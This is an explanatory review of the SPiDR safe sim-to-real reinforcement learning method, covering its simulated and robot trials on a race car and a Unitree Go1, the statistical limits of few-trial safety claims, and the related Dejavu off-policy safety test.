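SPiDR met the cost budget in all six tasks, while training in a single nominal simulator and plain domain randomisation exceeded it in every task. RAMU, an earlier algorithm for robust safe learning, did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, but on the race car SPiDR was the only method within budget. SPiDR's returns were close to the best achievable in the test simulator on the walker, quadruped, humanoid and race car.

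As and colleagues also tested whether domain randomisation just needed more variety on the race car. They widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still exceeded the budget. The training simulator does not model the forces between tyre and ground, so no throttle setting can imitate a skid. The simulated carts had the same defect because they all lacked a slope, but on the race car SPiDR's penalty was large enough to keep the car safe.

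It is less clear why this worked. In cart-pole swing-up, the training simulators differ only in motor strength, but the test changes the length of the pole. As with those carts, the simulators all make the same prediction when the action is zero, even if the pole length they share is wrong. As and colleagues find that the disagreement grows with the size of the action and, for any nonzero action, peaks when the pole is nearly upright. The penalty therefore partly discourages strong actions, which could make a policy safer under many kinds of change. A baseline that penalized only the strength of actions would show how much the disagreement itself contributes.

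The method was fairly insensitive to its settings:

- With ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators on the walker, quadruped and humanoid, every size from eight upwards kept the cost within budget, with little effect on the return. Training took only slightly longer than plain domain randomisation for sizes up to 32. (With one simulator the disagreement is zero, so the penalty vanishes.)
- On a cart-pole balancing task, a single weight, λ = 0.6, kept the constraint for all tested ranges of motor strength, though it gave up some return.
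- A policy that saw only small greyscale images of the cart-pole also met the budget. The penalty still used the simulator's true state during training.

Because the experimenter chooses the shift between the two simulators in tests like these, failures are informative. Domain randomisation, for example, exceeded the budget under shifts that look modest, so its average simulated cost is not a safe estimate. Successes are harder to generalise, because nobody knows whether a real robot differs from its simulator in the same way or by a similar amount.

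An experimenter can easily repeat any state in two simulators, but not on a robot. With two simulators, the experimenter could measure the one-step distance at many states, compute the value-error bound and compare it with the actual change in return or cost. Abdullah and colleagues come closest to this by plotting test returns alongside the Wasserstein distance from the reference. As and colleagues compare only the average penalty with the change in total cost.

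### A race car and a quadruped

The remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting tyres placed as obstacles. A motion-capture system tracked its position, and each policy ran for five trials. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn without bringing its joints too close to their limits. Each policy ran for ten trials with the same sequences of commands.

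On both robots, SPiDR's cost was within the budget, while domain randomisation went far over it, even though its policies had met the budget in simulation. The result on the Go1 was the same after As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with PPO. They plot the costs without printing the values.

SPiDR lost little performance. On the Go1, its return fell about as much from simulation to reality as domain randomisation's did. On the race car, its return was higher than domain randomisation's, because policies trained with plain domain randomisation drove fast and often overshot the goal. No theorem about SPiDR predicts this gain, since the guarantee covers only the cost.

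On the car, As and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training policies in simulation with a smaller cost budget, hoping the real cost would then stay within the original one. Cutting the budget to 7.5 and then to 0 reduced the real cost, but it still exceeded the original budget. At a budget of 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, so the failure is partly due to the solver. The result also illustrates the advantage of a penalty that varies between states, because a smaller budget imposes the same caution everywhere.

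RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials without falling. The comparison is uneven. RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in one nominal simulator, whereas SPiDR trained on randomised ones, and As and colleagues think this is the main reason for the falls. They didn't try RAMU with domain randomisation. The plain domain-randomisation policy is the fairer comparison, because it differs from SPiDR only in the penalty.

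### What the robot trials test

The robot trials test the simulators, the random settings, the learning algorithm, the penalty and its weight λ together. They don't measure the distance between the real kernel and the simulators at any state, so they cannot confirm the assumption behind the safety theorem.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Go1, because the joint-limit cost is discontinuous and so there is generally no finite L_C. The race car's cost is also discontinuous, at the edge of each obstacle. The robots stayed within budget under a penalty inspired by the theorem, but the theorem doesn't justify that penalty for these costs.

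The failure of domain randomisation is consistent with the theory, but almost any excess cost would have been, because the theory's bound on the excess depends on two unknown numbers.

As and colleagues lowered the weight λ in steps while monitoring the real cost, which complicates the claim that the method is safe on first deployment. The first deployment uses no real data and is safe if the initial λ is large enough. On the race car, they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65 and found that with 45 the car met the constraint and drove well. This good performance came from tuning on the real car. Domain randomisation received no comparable tuning, apart from the attempts with smaller budgets.

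Lowering λ also deliberately reduces the safety margin. Each measured cost comes from a few noisy trials, so an operator who keeps the smallest λ that seems safe will tend to pick one whose trials went well by luck. This is the optimizer's curse again, and fresh trials with the chosen λ would correct for it.

### How much a few trials can establish

Suppose that a policy fails with probability q in each trial, independently of the others. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

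| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ten successful trials are therefore compatible with a policy that fails one time in four, but they are enough to distinguish SPiDR from RAMU, which fell in most of its trials.

The robots ran more trials than the counts per policy suggest. On the project's web page, As and colleagues explain that the costs come from five random seeds with several runs for each. If all five Go1 policies walked ten trials without falling, those 50 successes put an upper limit of 5.8% on the average failure rate of those five policies. But an engineer who trains a sixth policy wants to know how often training produces a bad one, and five good policies only put an upper limit of 45% on that rate.

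The constraint applies to the average cost, and an average measured over a few trials can miss rare, high-cost failures. Suppose the budget is 5 and a run normally costs 1, but one run in twenty ends in a crash that costs 100. The expected cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, which is over budget. Yet ten trials have a probability of about 0.6 of containing no crash, in which case the measured average is 1.

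### Later work and other comparisons

No independent group appears to have published a replication of SPiDR's robot trials by early December 2026. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes other robot experiments with domain randomisation, in which policies trained in randomised simulators flew a quadrotor and turned objects with a robotic hand. It also describes an extension of the method that later manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube. Those experiments measured whether the robot could do the task. A policy can do a task well on average and still break a cost budget, so these successes do not contradict SPiDR's results for domain randomisation.

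The survey also covers methods that use real data to adjust the randomisation. One of them, SimOpt, changes the distribution of simulator settings until simulated runs match real ones. Comparing SimOpt with SPiDR would be worthwhile because both would use real trials, SimOpt to correct the simulators and SPiDR to choose λ.

Another response is to test each policy before it runs. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the individual policy in the actual environment. Strictly, the guarantee does cover individual policies, but SPiDR cannot verify that its penalty is large enough, so the objection is fair in practice.

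Their method, Dejavu, needs a policy that already runs safely on the real system. It reweights that policy's recorded runs to estimate what a new candidate would cost:

1. For each step of a recorded run, divide the probability that the candidate would have chosen the recorded action by the probability that the current policy chose it.
2. Multiply these ratios up to each step, and multiply that step's discounted cost by the result.
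3. Add up the weighted costs of each run. Their average over many runs estimates the candidate's expected cost in the real system.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit that remains valid however often the operator checks it, and deploy the candidate once the limit is within the budget.

The simulator's error doesn't enter this calculation, so the guarantee doesn't require a ball or a radius. A poor simulator only increases the amount of data the test needs. Tangri and Calliess also divide the permitted error probability among successive tests, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a fixed limit, however many candidates the operator tests. They tried the method on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

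A candidate policy must resemble the current one. If the current policy chooses left or right by tossing a coin and the candidate always goes left, only one recorded run in 1,024 agrees with the candidate for ten steps, and that run gets a weight of 1,024. Dejavu therefore assumes a known cap on the weights. If the true weights exceed the cap, the estimated cost can be too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The operator can check for this by averaging the capped weights, since the average falls below 1 when the cap removes a meaningful amount of weight. Training in the simulator can also penalize moving away from the current policy.

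SPiDR and Dejavu suit different stages of a robot's use. Dejavu reweights runs of a safe policy, which a new robot does not have, so the robot's first policy has to rely on the simulators and a sufficiently large λ. Once that policy has run safely for long enough, SPiDR can produce candidate replacements and Dejavu can test them.
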